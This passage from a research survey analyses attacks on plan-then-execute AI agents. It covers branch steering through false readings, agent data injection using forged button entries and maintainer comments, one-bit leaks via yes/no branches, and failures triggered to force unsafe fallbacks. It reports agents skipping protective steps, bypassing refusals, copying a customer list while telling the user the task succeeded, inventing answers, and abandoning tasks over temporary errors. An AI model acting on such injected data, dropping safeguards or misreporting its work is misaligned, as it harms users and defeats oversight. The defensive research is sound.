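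This method can reach targets that a forgery cannot, because the attacker doesn't have to imitate the link or control the page it leads to. A drug company, for example, could use it to draw agents to its own product. But Foerster and colleagues computed the pattern only for UI-TARS, whose weights are public, and left attacks on several models at once to future work. Images made to deceive one model often fail against another, so an attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses would find the attack much harder.

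### What the plan must already contain

An attacker who can only choose among planned actions is limited by what the plan contains. Foerster and colleagues compared possible goals on this basis:

| Attacker's goal | What the plan must contain | What the attacker must falsify |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A search for a predictable element, such as a cookie notice | One reading |
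| Make the task fail | A search that can lead into a dead end | One reading |
| Make the agent click a chosen element | A search for some element | The position returned, by altering an image if imitation won't work |
| Transfer money or submit a form | A sensitive submission step | At least two readings that fit together |
| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later step that sends data | Both steps |
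| Do something absent from the plan | Not applicable | Impossible |

Most attackers gain nothing by making a task fail, but a business might do it to agents visiting a competitor. A transfer is harder to cause, since the attacker might have to falsify the positions of both the recipient field and the confirm button. The agent must also be logged in at the right moment, and the attacker can't observe whether it is.

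The ranking is a sensible guide to which plans are most dangerous, but it probably overstates the difficulty of the more serious goals, partly because a single page can supply several falsehoods. In the toner plan, the attacker needs the quarantined model to report both a failed order and a false contact address, and one advertisement can display both. If each false reading succeeds with probability 0.9 and the two are independent, both succeed with probability 0.9² = 0.81. But a model that reports one falsehood from an advertisement will probably report the other, so the true figure may be closer to 0.9.

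An attacker can sometimes cause a transfer with one falsehood instead of two. If the plan takes the account number from an invoice, as in Girrens and Wang's example, the attacker only has to change that number, and the recipient field and confirm button can both be genuine.

Redirection is the easiest goal, and it can make the others easier. An attacker who places an ad controls only one banner, but once the agent follows the link, the attacker controls the whole page and can determine the result of every check the rest of the plan makes on it. The harm still depends on which steps remain.

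Even stealing data can take just one false answer from the quarantined model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example with a computer-checked proof. A plan reads the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, then asks the quarantined model a question about both. Depending on the answer, the plan sends the attacker either a 1 or a 0. A correct answer would depend only on the email. But if the email makes the model answer 1 exactly when the notes say 1, the message reveals whether the notes say 1. Both numbers are harmless constants that the planner wrote, so a monitor that looks for private data in outgoing messages lets them through.

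A single yes/no branch of this kind reveals at most one bit, but *k* of them can distinguish up to 2^*k* possible secrets, so twenty could pick out one value from about a million. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close this channel by also tracking which data determined the branch taken.

In the toner plan, one false "no" when the interpreter checks whether the order went through takes it into the branch that emails payment details. Some designers have nonetheless treated yes/no answers as relatively safe. FIDES, a system related to CaMeL, labels data by trust and confidentiality and checks those labels before each tool call. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it has an option to let yes/no answers and choices from short lists pass its checks because their influence is bounded, although its designers left the option off in their own evaluation. This bound limits how much information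 an answer carries, but not how much harm it can do.

The last row of the ranking also depends on how specific the planned actions are. An interpreter can guarantee that it won't call `send_email` if the plan never does, but it can't guarantee as much about what a `click` will do, because that depends on the click's position, which the quarantined model supplies.

### How often the attacks succeed

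Zingrillo and colleagues released STEER-Bench in October 2026 to measure such attacks systematically. It contains 101 tasks in nine domains, including bank transfers, warehouse logistics and changes to drug doses. Some tasks appear in several configurations, so there are 199 cases with an attack and 138 without. The attack cases are divided into nine suites. Each attack case has a defined harmful outcome, and the test environment's record of the agent's actions determines whether it occurred.

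COBRA blocked all 199 attacks, but most of the cases test features specific to COBRA, and only 74 can also run on other agents. Attacks succeeded in 65 of these (87.8%) against CaMeL-NOVA and in 67 (90.5%) against a ReAct-style agent with no fixed plan. UI-TARS read the screen in both agents. It also chose the ReAct agent's actions, while GPT-5 wrote CaMeL-NOVA's plans.

The paper gives the results for each suite as rounded percentages. Together with the totals, these are enough to work out most of the underlying counts:

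| Suite | What the attack tries to do | Shared cases | CaMeL-NOVA | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Change a value in an authorized action | 23 to 25 | 96% | 96% |
| S2 | Send an authorized action to the wrong destination | 24 | 88% | 92% |
| S4 | Move an operation between the web and MCP tools | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| S5 | Supply a value that should come from a trusted source | 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |
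| S7 | Add an action that is not in the plan | 9 | 89% | 89% |
| S8 | Use a permission left over from an earlier branch | 5 | 40% | 40% |
| S9 | Break a limit inside four nested branches | 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% |

The other two suites, S3 and S6, test MCP calls and changes to approved tool or site descriptions, which these agents don't support.

The two agents differ by only two cases, one in S2 and one in S4. Zingrillo and colleagues ran each agent once per case, so repeating the runs could easily remove or reverse this difference. The results are not good evidence that CaMeL-NOVA's fixed plan protected it against these attacks. The low rate in S8 comes from two successes in five cases. Attacks that depend on an earlier stage of the task may be harder to carry out, but five cases are too few to tell.

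Eight of the nine S7 attacks succeeded, even though they try to make the agent do something outside its plan, which CaMeL-NOVA's interpreter should prevent. The paper doesn't explain why. The harmful outcomes may have required only clicks, which the plan already included, but on elements the planner had not intended. CaMeL-NOVA did prevent all 51 attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues took from OS-Harm, an older benchmark that includes attempts to make computer-use agents take unauthorized actions. Its control-flow integrity therefore stops some attacks, but the S7 result suggests that the protection has gaps when actions are as general as a click.

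The headline figure of 87.8% also includes attacks that can succeed without branch steering. In S1, which makes up about a third of the shared cases, the attack changes a value but not the authorized action or its destination. This can work on the branch the user intended, or in a plan with no branches. In S2, which makes up another third, a false address can redirect an action on the intended path.

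STEER-Bench also doesn't vary the number of branches, so it can't show whether a plan with 40 branches is more vulnerable than one with four. Testing whether fallbacks make a plan less secure would require running the same attacks on plans for the same task that differ only in how many fallbacks they have. S9 includes four nested branches, but at most three of its cases are in the comparison, and it has no matching plans without the nesting.

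The rates are also weak evidence of how often agents would come to harm on ordinary websites, since Zingrillo and colleagues designed the cases to test particular protections. CaMeL-NOVA also lacks the security policies that CaMeL can apply to tool calls. Foerster and colleagues left these out because a policy can't determine from a click alone whether it opens a preview or submits a payment. An agent that uses well-defined tools and enforces such policies might do better.

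### False data where injected instructions fail

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared false data directly with injected instructions. They define *agent data injection* as an attack that makes a model mistake an outsider's text for data from a trusted part of the system, such as the sender of an email, the identifier of a button or the result of a tool call.

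Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *D*_T the trusted data, *D*_U the untrusted data and *D*_A the text that the attacker adds to the untrusted data, with ‖ standing for insertion. When an injected instruction works, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

LLM(*I*, (*D*_T, *D*_U ‖ *D*_A)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D*_A, (*D*_T, *D*_U)).

When agent data injection works, the instructions stay the same, but the model behaves as if the attacker's text were trusted data:

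LLM(*I*, (*D*_T, *D*_U ‖ *D*_A)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*_T ‖ *D*_A, *D*_U)).

For example, a user asks a web agent to summarize product reviews. The agent's software numbers the elements on the page so that the model can refer to them. An attacker posts a review containing text that looks like the entry for a "Read More" button, but with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. The model, still trying to do what the user asked, tries to open more reviews and buys the product instead.

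This attack worked against Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed against ChatGPT Atlas, which used random identifiers that the attacker couldn't predict. In another attack, a comment forged to look like a project maintainer's led the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to run an attacker's command. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

The attacks exploit how language models read structured text. A conventional program separates records by exact punctuation and treats anything inside a text field as plain text. But a language model may treat similar punctuation inside the field as the start of a new record, such as a quotation mark that the software has marked as ordinary text.

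Choi and colleagues added 108 data attacks to AgentDojo's 935 instruction attacks and ran them all with GPT-5.2 as the model. Instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent with no added defence, and at most 0.7% of the time against any defended agent. Data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent, 40.7% against the plan-then-execute system IsolateGPT, and 25.0% against CaMeL without security policies. In IsolateGPT and CaMeL, the plan stayed intact, but later steps used false values. A filter trained to detect prompt injection flagged 326 of the 935 instruction attacks and none of the 108 data attacks.

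The comparison somewhat favours the data attacks, because they were new, while the instruction attacks came from an established benchmark and weren't adapted to GPT-5.2. Dongol cites work in which attacks tailored to their targets got past twelve recent defences, so injected instructions may still be dangerous despite the rates below 1%. But the results show that a model can resist a large set of known injected instructions and still act on false data. For such a model, keeping the planner away from untrusted text removes a risk that was already small in these tests and leaves much of the larger risk from false data.

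Agent data injection is one way to steer an agent into a chosen branch. In the toner plan, a seller could put a fake checkout record with the status "failed" in a product description. If the checkout result includes that description, the quarantined model might mistake the record for the shop's own reply and report that the order did not go through. A forged out-of-stock notice works without this confusion, because the model correctly treats it as part of the page and accepts it as true. The rates Choi and colleagues measured cover only attacks that pass as trusted data, and most AgentDojo plans have few branches to steer.

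CaMeL with its normal policies let 23.1% of the data attacks through, partly because a bug removed the labels from values that the quarantined model had extracted. Its strict mode stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent then completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent.

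## Recovery branches and failures caused on purpose

A fake cookie notice works only if the quarantined model classifies it as real. A recovery branch is often easier for an attacker to trigger, because it runs when something fails, and the attacker may be able to cause a real failure instead of faking one.

### Why failures make easy triggers

A recovery branch usually runs in response to an error message, a timeout or a missing page element. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to cause such failures without sending the agent any text. If several applications share a quota of requests to a file-scanning service, an attacker who controls one of them can use up the quota so that the service rejects the agent's requests. An attacker who controls another program on the agent's computer can generate enough disk or network traffic to make shared services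 slow down or fail.

When an attacker causes a real failure, the agent observes it correctly, so checking the observation more carefully doesn't help. If an attacker blocks the checkout in the toner plan, even a flawless reader would report that the order did not go through. Faking a successful order would be harder, because the attacker would need a believable confirmation with the right product and price.

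Agents are also good at noticing explicit errors. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents detected three kinds of tool fault that came with an error message at nearly identical rates, but detected a fault without an error message 32 percentage points less often.

Recovery branches run less often than the main path, so their flaws are easier to miss. A developer who tests a plan a few times may never see some of its recovery branches run. These branches can also be more permissive, since a planner adds them for when the preferred method isn't available. In the toner plan, for example, the main path pays through the shop's checkout, while Branch 2 puts the payment details in an email.

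### The POODLE attack

The best-documented precedent comes from web encryption. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on a version of the encryption protocol, in an exchange called a *handshake*. In 2014 most browsers and servers supported several versions of TLS and still supported its predecessor, SSL 3.0, from 1996. The handshake protects the choice of version against tampering, so two up-to-date parties would normally settle on a recent one.

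Some old servers couldn't handle a handshake that offered a TLS version they didn't know. Browsers worked around this by retrying with older versions, going as far back as SSL 3.0. The handshake's protection didn't cover these retries, because each one started a new handshake.

Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, showed how to exploit the retries. An attacker who controls the network between browser and server blocks every handshake that offers TLS. The browser treats the server as an old one and connects with SSL 3.0, even if both sides support TLS 1.2. The attacker then exploits a flaw in the old protocol. (POODLE stands for "Padding Oracle On Downgraded Legacy Encryption".)

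The flaw concerns padding. One of SSL 3.0's encryption methods divides data into blocks, typically of 16 bytes, and combines each block with the encrypted block before it. The sender fills up the last block with padding, whose final byte gives the number of padding bytes before it. SSL 3.0's integrity check covers the data but not the padding, so the server can't tell whether someone has changed the padding.

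The attacker wants the cookie that identifies a logged-in user, and obtains it one byte at a time:

1. A script on a page the attacker controls makes the browser send requests to the target site. The browser attaches the cookie automatically.
2. The script adjusts the length of each request so that padding fills the whole last block and the first unknown byte of the cookie is the last byte of an earlier block.
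3. On the network, the attacker replaces the last encrypted block, *C*_n, with that earlier block, *C*_i.
4. The server decrypts the substitute and normally accepts the request only if its final byte comes out as 15, the correct value for a full block of padding. This happens about once in 256 requests.
5. When the server accepts, the attacker calculates the cookie byte.

The calculation uses the exclusive-or operation, ⊕. If *P*_i is the unencrypted version of *C*_i and [15] denotes the last byte of a block, then

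*P*_i[15] = 15 ⊕ *C*_(n−1)[15] ⊕ *C*_(i−1)[15].

The attacker can see both encrypted blocks on the right-hand side, so they don't need a key. Shifting the request by one byte exposes the next byte of the cookie. A 16-byte cookie takes about 16 × 256 = 4,096 requests, which a script can send without the user noticing.

### Exposing the fallback or removing it

*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015; RFC 7507) specifies a signal that lets a server detect a forced fallback. When a browser retries a connection with an older version of TLS, it adds a marker to its opening message to show that this is a fallback. If the server supports a newer version than the browser is now offering, the fallback was unnecessary, and the server ends the connection with an alert. A server too old to recognize the marker ignores it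 and connects as before.

The signal kept old servers reachable, but it had costs and gaps:

- It works only if both browser and server support it. According to Qualys' *SSL 3 is dead, killed by the POODLE attack* (2014), a security company's blog post, Google had added it to Chrome and its own sites in February 2014, while Mozilla planned to add it to Firefox in early 2015.
- It can't distinguish attacks from accidents. If a network glitch causes the retry, the server still rejects it, and the browser has to start again with its newest version.
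- It can lock visitors out of a site that runs a mixture of old and updated servers. An old server causes the browser to fall back, and an updated one then rejects the retry. To avoid this, operators have to update every server before they enable the newer protocol on any of them.
- It does nothing for connections to servers that support only SSL 3.0.

The other repair was to remove the old protocol. Barnes, Thomson and colleagues (2015), in *Deprecating Secure Sockets Layer Version 3.0* (RFC 7568), prohibited the use of SSL 3.0. They explained that the fixes made to later versions couldn't be applied to it, because those fixes relied on protocol extensions, which SSL 3.0 doesn't support.

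Removing SSL 3.0 meant losing contact with anything that hadn't been upgraded. Mozilla's *The POODLE Attack and the End of SSL 3.0* (2014) announced that Firefox would turn the protocol off. Only 0.3% of transactions used it, but that was still millions a day. By Mozilla's account, about 0.42% of the million most popular domains, or about 4,200, relied on it in some way, usually because of a single subdomain. Princeton CITP's post *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security* says that SSL 3.0 had been obsolete for 15 years, but browser vendors had put off removing it because they didn't want users to lose access to outdated servers.

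A later standard, Moriarty and Farrell's *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2021), also prohibited fallback to those two versions, on the grounds that fewer protocols and fallback options mean a smaller attack surface. Moriarty and Farrell accepted that this would break connections to some older systems. They also retired the 2015 signal, because TLS 1.3 has its own way of detecting a downgrade.

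Removal is easy to apply to agents, since a planner can leave out Branch 2. The signal is harder to copy. It works because an honest server has information the browser lacks about which versions the server supports. An agent could similarly ask Supplier A's order system whether the checkout is working, but this helps only if the answer comes through a channel that the attacker can't block or alter.

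### Agents that look for a substitute

Ma and colleagues tested whether agents, too, give up protection when something fails. Each of their 12 tasks requires a protective step before a risky one, such as backing up a file before editing it, scanning a document before uploading it, or checking access rights before querying a database. Seven models attempted the tasks under three conditions, for a total of 756 runs. The agents chose their actions as they went, and nothing outside the model forced them to take the protective step.

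| | No failures | Random failures | Protective step fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Runs with an unprotected action | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Runs that lost protection after a failure | – | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |

A third of the runs lacked protection even when nothing failed, so recovery explains only part of the problem. The gap between 3.6% and 16.5% also partly reflects how often agents encountered a failure in each condition. But 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a failure still completed the task, so a user who looked only at the result would not have noticed the loss.

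The models differed widely. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs where the protective step failed. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped protection after a failure either, but mainly because it skipped the protective step from the start in 25 of its 36 runs. In a further experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro lost protection after a failure in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it could fail up to three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase. In 68 runs, agents went ahead even after a verification tool had confirmed that protection was missing.

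*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) makes the substitute openly harmful. The agent has two tools that can complete its task and an explicit warning about the consequences of using one of them. Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error attributed to the backend system. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources, giving 5,874 tasks. On a measure of how readily models choose the harmful tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8%, but 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning was unchanged. Scores rose with the pressure, so repeated failure alone doesn't explain them.

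In more ordinary settings, whether a substitute action is harmful may depend on facts the agent hasn't checked. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Wang, Wu and colleagues in which agents met everyday faults such as rate limits. One possible substitute was to force an update to a shared code repository, which is harmless unless it deletes someone else's work. Agents overstepped their task in 23% to 97% of the risky scenarios.

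Lian and colleagues examined whether agents distinguish a broken tool from a refusal. In each of their 43 scenarios, one tool fails and another can achieve the same result. The agent should switch tools if the error message cites a technical fault, but stop if it cites a policy that forbids the result. Across nine inexpensive models, agents switched in 17% to 67% of runs after a fault and in 3% to 30% after a refusal. When the message gave no reason, they behaved much as they did after a fault.

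When the refusal included one more sentence suggesting the other tool in case the first was unavailable, the rate rose to between 46% and 100% in seven of the nine models. Such suggestions are common. At least 26 of the 99 most downloaded MCP servers on one software registry put recovery advice in their failure messages. In a trial with real software, after a refusal with a suggestion, GPT-4o mini copied a customer list into an outside vendor's folder in 9 of 10 runs. Each time, it told the user that the task had succeeded. Newer models aren't necessarily safer. GPT-6 Luna bypassed 75% of refusals that came with a suggestion.

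### Fallbacks written in advance

The agents in these experiments chose a substitute after the failure. With a committed plan, the planner chooses it beforehand and never sees the error message, so a suggestion in that message can't influence which tools the fallback uses. A reviewer can also inspect the fallback before anything goes wrong.

In other respects a committed plan is worse. An agent that chooses at run time may stop when a substitute looks dangerous, but an interpreter runs the fallback every time its condition holds. The planner also has to decide in advance which failures to distinguish. The toner plan checks only whether the order went through, and an order could fail because the website crashed or because the user's bank refused the payment. Branch 2 emails the payment details in both cases, although a refusal by the bank may be a good reason to stop.

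Some fallbacks are fixed in advance but don't appear in the plan. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists error handlers that come with agent software, including a Google plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times. If an interpreter used such a handler, a single `checkout` line could produce several attempts, and a reviewer who read only the plan wouldn't know about the retries.

The failure rates above therefore don't carry over to committed plans. A direct test would be to have planners write complete plans for tasks like those of Ma and colleagues, then count how many contain a fallback that skips the protective step.

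### When a fallback repeats an action

A step that appears to have failed may have worked. Suppose the agent submits its order to Supplier A, the shop charges the user, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees only a timeout. If the plan then has it retry or order elsewhere, the user pays twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes this as a common and often overlooked problem, which can also arise from an error message or an out-of-date reading. Agents that choose their own recovery are prone to it because they tend to assume that a failure is temporary and retry with small changes, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026).

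An attacker who can interrupt the connection at the right moment can cause this on purpose. The attacker might be a dishonest seller who profits from the second order, or someone who just wants to cost the user money.

There are two standard precautions. An *idempotency key* is a unique identifier that the buyer's software creates once per purchase and sends with every attempt. If the shop receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result and doesn't charge again. A *status check* asks the shop whether the action took effect before the agent repeats it. A more careful version of the toner plan could use both:

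```
key    = new_key()                        # one per purchase
result = checkout("toner", SUPPLIER_A, key)

if result == timeout:
    status = order_status(SUPPLIER_A, key)
    if   status == not_placed: checkout("toner", SUPPLIER_A, key)
    elif status == unknown:    stop_and_ask_user()
```

The key matters even with the status check. If the original request is merely slow, the shop may report that no order exists and then process that request a moment later. Because the retry has the same key, the shop still creates only one order.

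Neither precaution covers every case. A key works only if the shop supports it, and an agent that works by clicking buttons usually can't attach one. Such an agent can check the status by opening the order history, but a forged notice on that page could make the quarantined model report that there is no order. A key also has no effect across suppliers, because Supplier B doesn't know what Supplier A has processed. Before ordering from Supplier B, the agent would have to confirm that Supplier A has no order, or cancel the existing one.

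Limits on individual payments don't solve the problem either. Two $180 orders each satisfy the user's $200 limit but together cost $360. Zingrillo and colleagues state that COBRA's checks on requests don't limit how many times an agent performs a permitted operation. None of STEER-Bench's suites tests for repeated payments, so COBRA's results on the benchmark don't measure its resistance to this attack.

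### Stopping or continuing

The simplest response to a failure is to stop and tell the user. This leaves no fallback for an attacker to exploit, but anyone who can cause a failure can block the task, and accidental failures block it too. *ComplexMCP* (2026) found that models, especially GPT-5, already tend to abandon tasks over temporary errors that a retry would have overcome.

Ma and colleagues measured both costs with four models in three setups. The first allowed unprotected actions, the second blocked them with software outside the model, and the third also told the agent which protection was missing and how else to obtain it. All 97 losses of protection occurred in the setup without blocking. When the protective service failed there, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks, but only 7 with protection intact. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance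 added. Guidance raised DeepSeek Flash's protected completions from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. An agent can therefore continue safely if an equally protective alternative exists and the agent can find it. In a committed plan, the planner would have to include that alternative in advance, for example a second scanning service.

Lian and colleagues compared defences on four models when each failure message suggested another tool:

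| Defence | High-risk refusals bypassed | Recovery after technical faults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 83% |
| Remove suggestions from all failure messages | 18% | 34% |
| Remove suggestions from refusals only | 18% | 82% |
| The same, and block any later call that would achieve a refused result | 0% | 82% |
| Have a second model approve each later call | 7% | 9% |

The defences that treated all failures alike lost most of the recoveries, while those that distinguished refusals from faults lost almost none. The 0% follows from the design, because the test software could recognize every call that would achieve a refused result. A real system would have to recognize such calls for itself.

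Explicit instructions on when to quit made agents substantially safer with little loss of performance in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which tested 12 models on 144 high-stakes scenarios. An agent that stops also has to tell the user that it didn't finish the task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confidently invented answer, which is worse than an honest failure because the user has no reason to look for another solution.

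The right choice in the toner plan differs by branch. Ordering from Supplier B keeps the same price limit and uses a shop the user named, so continuing carries little risk once the agent knows that no order exists at Supplier A. Emailing payment details could do far more harm than a toner delay, so the plan should stop there. Checkouts rarely fail by accident, but that doesn't justify keeping Branch 2, because an attacker who profits from it can make them fail. Similarly, SSL 3.0 carried only 0.3% of web transactions, but that didn't limit how often an attacker could force a browser to use it.

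## Attack-surface metrics applied to a branching plan

A score for how much each branch exposes the user would help in deciding which branches to keep in a plan. Since 2003, security engineers have scored operating systems by the features an attacker could use. This kind of score works poorly on the toner plan because it counts the attacker's openings but mostly leaves out where each one leads. A plan can therefore score better after a change that makes it more dangerous.

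### Howard's quotient

*Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* (Howard, Pincus and Wing, 2003) judges whether a new version of a program is safer than the old one by counting attack opportunities rather than known bugs. A bug count is a poor measure because it leaves out undiscovered bugs and treats serious and trivial ones alike. Howard, a security engineer at Microsoft, had listed 17 features of Windows that attackers often use, such as open network sockets, running services and guest accounts. Pincus and Wing added three more, all of them ways for a browser or mail program to run scripts or other active content.

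Howard's *relative attack surface quotient* (RASQ) gives each instance of a feature a weight and adds up the weights:

RASQ = Σ_τ Σ_i *ω*(*τ*_i),

where *τ* runs over the types of feature, *τ*_i is the *i*th instance of a type, and *ω* is its weight. An open socket has a weight of 1.0. A named pipe, which is a channel that outsiders usually can't reach over the internet, has 0.8. A service has 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. An account has 0.7, plus 0.9 if it is a guest account. A machine with three sockets, one named pipe, one default service with administrator rights and a guest account therefore scores 3.0 + 0.8 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 7.5.

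Real systems score much higher. Windows NT 4.0 with Microsoft's web server scored 598.3, and Windows 2000, which came with the web server switched on, scored 342.2. After the researchers applied Microsoft's security checklists, the scores fell to 395.4 and 305.1.

The evidence that these scores track security was anecdotal. Users generally considered Windows 2000 more secure than NT 4.0, and Code Red did not infect machines set up according to the checklists. One comparison is a counterexample, since NT 4.0 with the checklist applied scored higher than Windows 2000 without it, yet Code Red infected many machines with the Windows 2000 setup and none with the NT 4.0 setup. One of the three researchers was among the Windows 2000 users infected by Code Red and another worm, Nimda, without knowing that they were running a web server.

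Howard and colleagues advised against relying on the total. Two systems can have equal totals but be open to different attacks, for example if one has ten instances of one feature and none of another, and the second has the reverse. They preferred to compare the counts feature by feature, and only between versions of the same system facing the same threats. By that rule, one can compare two plans for buying toner, but not a toner plan with a plan for booking a flight.

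The quotient also adds up channels, services and accounts separately, a limitation that matters more for plans. A socket therefore counts the same whether it leads to a service with administrator rights or to an ordinary one. Applied to a plan, the quotient would count a branch condition the same whether the branch emails payment details or asks the user a question.

### Damage potential and effort

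Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced the fixed list of features with a general rule. An attacker has to send data into a system or get data out of it, so the attack surface consists of the resources that make this possible:

- *methods*, which are pieces of code that receive data from outside (*entry points*) or send data out (*exit points*);
- *channels*, such as network connections;
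- *untrusted data items*, such as files that both the attacker and the system can use.

Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. If *M*, *C* and *I* are the sets of methods, channels and data items, *d* is damage potential and *e* is effort, the attack surface is the triple

⟨ Σ_{m∈M} *d*(*m*)/*e*(*m*), Σ_{c∈C} *d*(*c*)/*e*(*c*), Σ_{i∈I} *d*(*i*)/*e*(*i*) ⟩.

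Keeping separate totals for methods, channels and data avoids adding sockets to files, but it can leave two systems unranked if one has more exposed methods and the other has more exposed channels.

According to Tamimi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Privilege-based Reduction Strategies for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the damage potential of a method depends on the privileges it runs with, and that of a channel or data item depends on its type. Effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first acquire. A method that runs with full administrator privileges and accepts requests from anyone therefore scores higher than one that runs with few privileges and requires a login. An analyst can look up these properties but still has to turn them into numbers.

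Manadhata and Wing tested the metric in three exploratory studies. They analysed Microsoft's security bulletins, surveyed Linux administrators, and examined security patches for the Firefox browser and the ProFTPD file server, most of which lowered the score. These results support the metric's choice of factors, but they don't show that attackers succeed less often against systems with lower scores.

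Researchers differ on whether a smaller attack surface means better security. Moshtari, Okutan and Mirakhorli (2021), in *A Grounded Theory Based Approach to Characterize Software Attack Surfaces*, state that earlier studies found applications with smaller attack surfaces to be less vulnerable. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, warn that reducing the attack surface doesn't necessarily improve security. Uninstalling security software, for instance, shrinks the attack surface. Both can be right, since removing features usually helps but a few features protect the system.

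The score also depends on which components the analyst thinks to count, so two analysts could reach different totals for the same program. Moshtari and colleagues reviewed 810 vulnerability reports and 634 catalogued types of weakness, and found 254 attack-surface components that earlier work had not listed. Earlier work had covered, on average, only 6.7% of the components they identified in source code.

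Pendleton and colleagues describe a proposed refinement, which they attribute to Nayak and others, that counts only the parts of the attack surface that someone has exercised. They note that this suits the study of past incidents but may not predict future ones. Applied to plans, it would wrongly leave out recovery branches that rarely run by accident but that an attacker can trigger at will. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* adds public data on known vulnerabilities to the ratio of damage potential to effort and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. This can help with established software, but a new plan has no record of known vulnerabilities.

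### Scoring the toner plan

The toner plan has four entry points, one for each question to the quarantined model. The answers about stock, price and the outcome of the order decide branch conditions, and the contact address goes into the email. The exit points are the order at Supplier B, the checkout at Supplier A and the email. This count excludes the request that fetches the page and the question to the user, who is trusted. The plan keeps no files, so its total for data items is zero. The attacker in the running example can reach the plan through only one channel, Supplier A's website.

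If an analyst estimates damage potential from privileges and effort from access rights, as Manadhata and Wing do, all four entry points score the same. The same quarantined model answers all four questions, and it has no tools, so its privileges are the same each time. Anyone who can buy an advertisement on the site can try to influence every answer. The three exit points also score alike, because the interpreter makes all three calls on the user's behalf. If every resource has a ratio of 1, the methods in the plan score 7.

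This score falls when someone removes a safeguard. If the planner leaves out the price limit, the agent buys from Supplier A at any price. It no longer needs to ask for the toner's price, so the plan's score drops from 7 to 6. The more careful version, in which the agent asks Supplier A for the order's status before retrying, scores higher because it has an extra entry point.

To get a more sensible result, the analyst has to judge how much harm each resource can lead to. Suppose leaking payment details counts as 5 and everything else as 1. The analyst then has to rate the effort the leak takes. Foerster and colleagues would rate it as difficult because it takes two false answers, but one advertisement can supply both, which is a reason to rate it as easy. The table shows the result for each rating, with effort set to 1 for all other resources.

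| Resource | Damage potential | Ratio if the leak is easy (effort 1) | Ratio if the leak is hard (effort 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about stock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer about price | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Order at Supplier B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checkout at Supplier A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer about whether the order went through | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Contact address | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Email with payment details | 5 | 5 | 1 |
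| Total | | 19 | 7 |

Branch 2 accounts for 15 of 19 points if the leak is easy and 3 of 7 if it is hard. An analyst could defend either result, and so could choose the one that supports keeping or removing the branch. The sum also counts one leak three times, because the attacker needs the false report, the false address and the email together to cause it.

Tamimi and colleagues adapted the metric to power-grid control systems. Their version has a similar problem with effort but measures damage better. They multiply the impact of an attack on a connection by the connection's exposure, which is 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the total of points for protection. Strong encryption with AES earns 3 points, the obsolete DES earns 1, and using a cable instead of a wireless link earns 1. A connection protected only by DES therefore has the same exposure as one protected only by a cable, and it is hard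 to see why these should be equal. They measure impact, however, by a quantity that matters to the grid's operator, such as the megawatts of demand that would go unserved. The equivalent for the toner plan would be the money a path could cost the user, which is easier to argue about than a rating from 1 to 5.

### A score for an agent system

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, applied these ideas to language-model agents. OpenClaw is a system that people run on their own machines, in which one or more agents propose actions and a controller carries them out with access to the file system, the network and the command line. Their score adds up the risk from each exposed interface:

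*A* = Σ_i *P*_i · *I*_i · *γ*_i · *λ*_i.

*P*_i is the probability that an attack on interface *i* succeeds, *I*_i is the share of the system's resources the attacker could then reach, *γ*_i is the gain in privilege, and *λ*_i reflects how long the interface stays exploitable. All four are scaled between 0 and 1.

The main advance over the older metrics is that *P*_i comes from repeated trial attacks. An analyst who ran such trials on the toner plan could measure how hard it is to fake a failed order instead of guessing. But the result would hold only for the attacks tested, and a more convincing forgery might succeed more often.

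The privilege term works less well for branch steering. Jamshidi and colleagues calculate privilege from the number of credentials and actions available, on the scale

*Priv* = *α*|*C*| + *β* log(|*A*| + 1),

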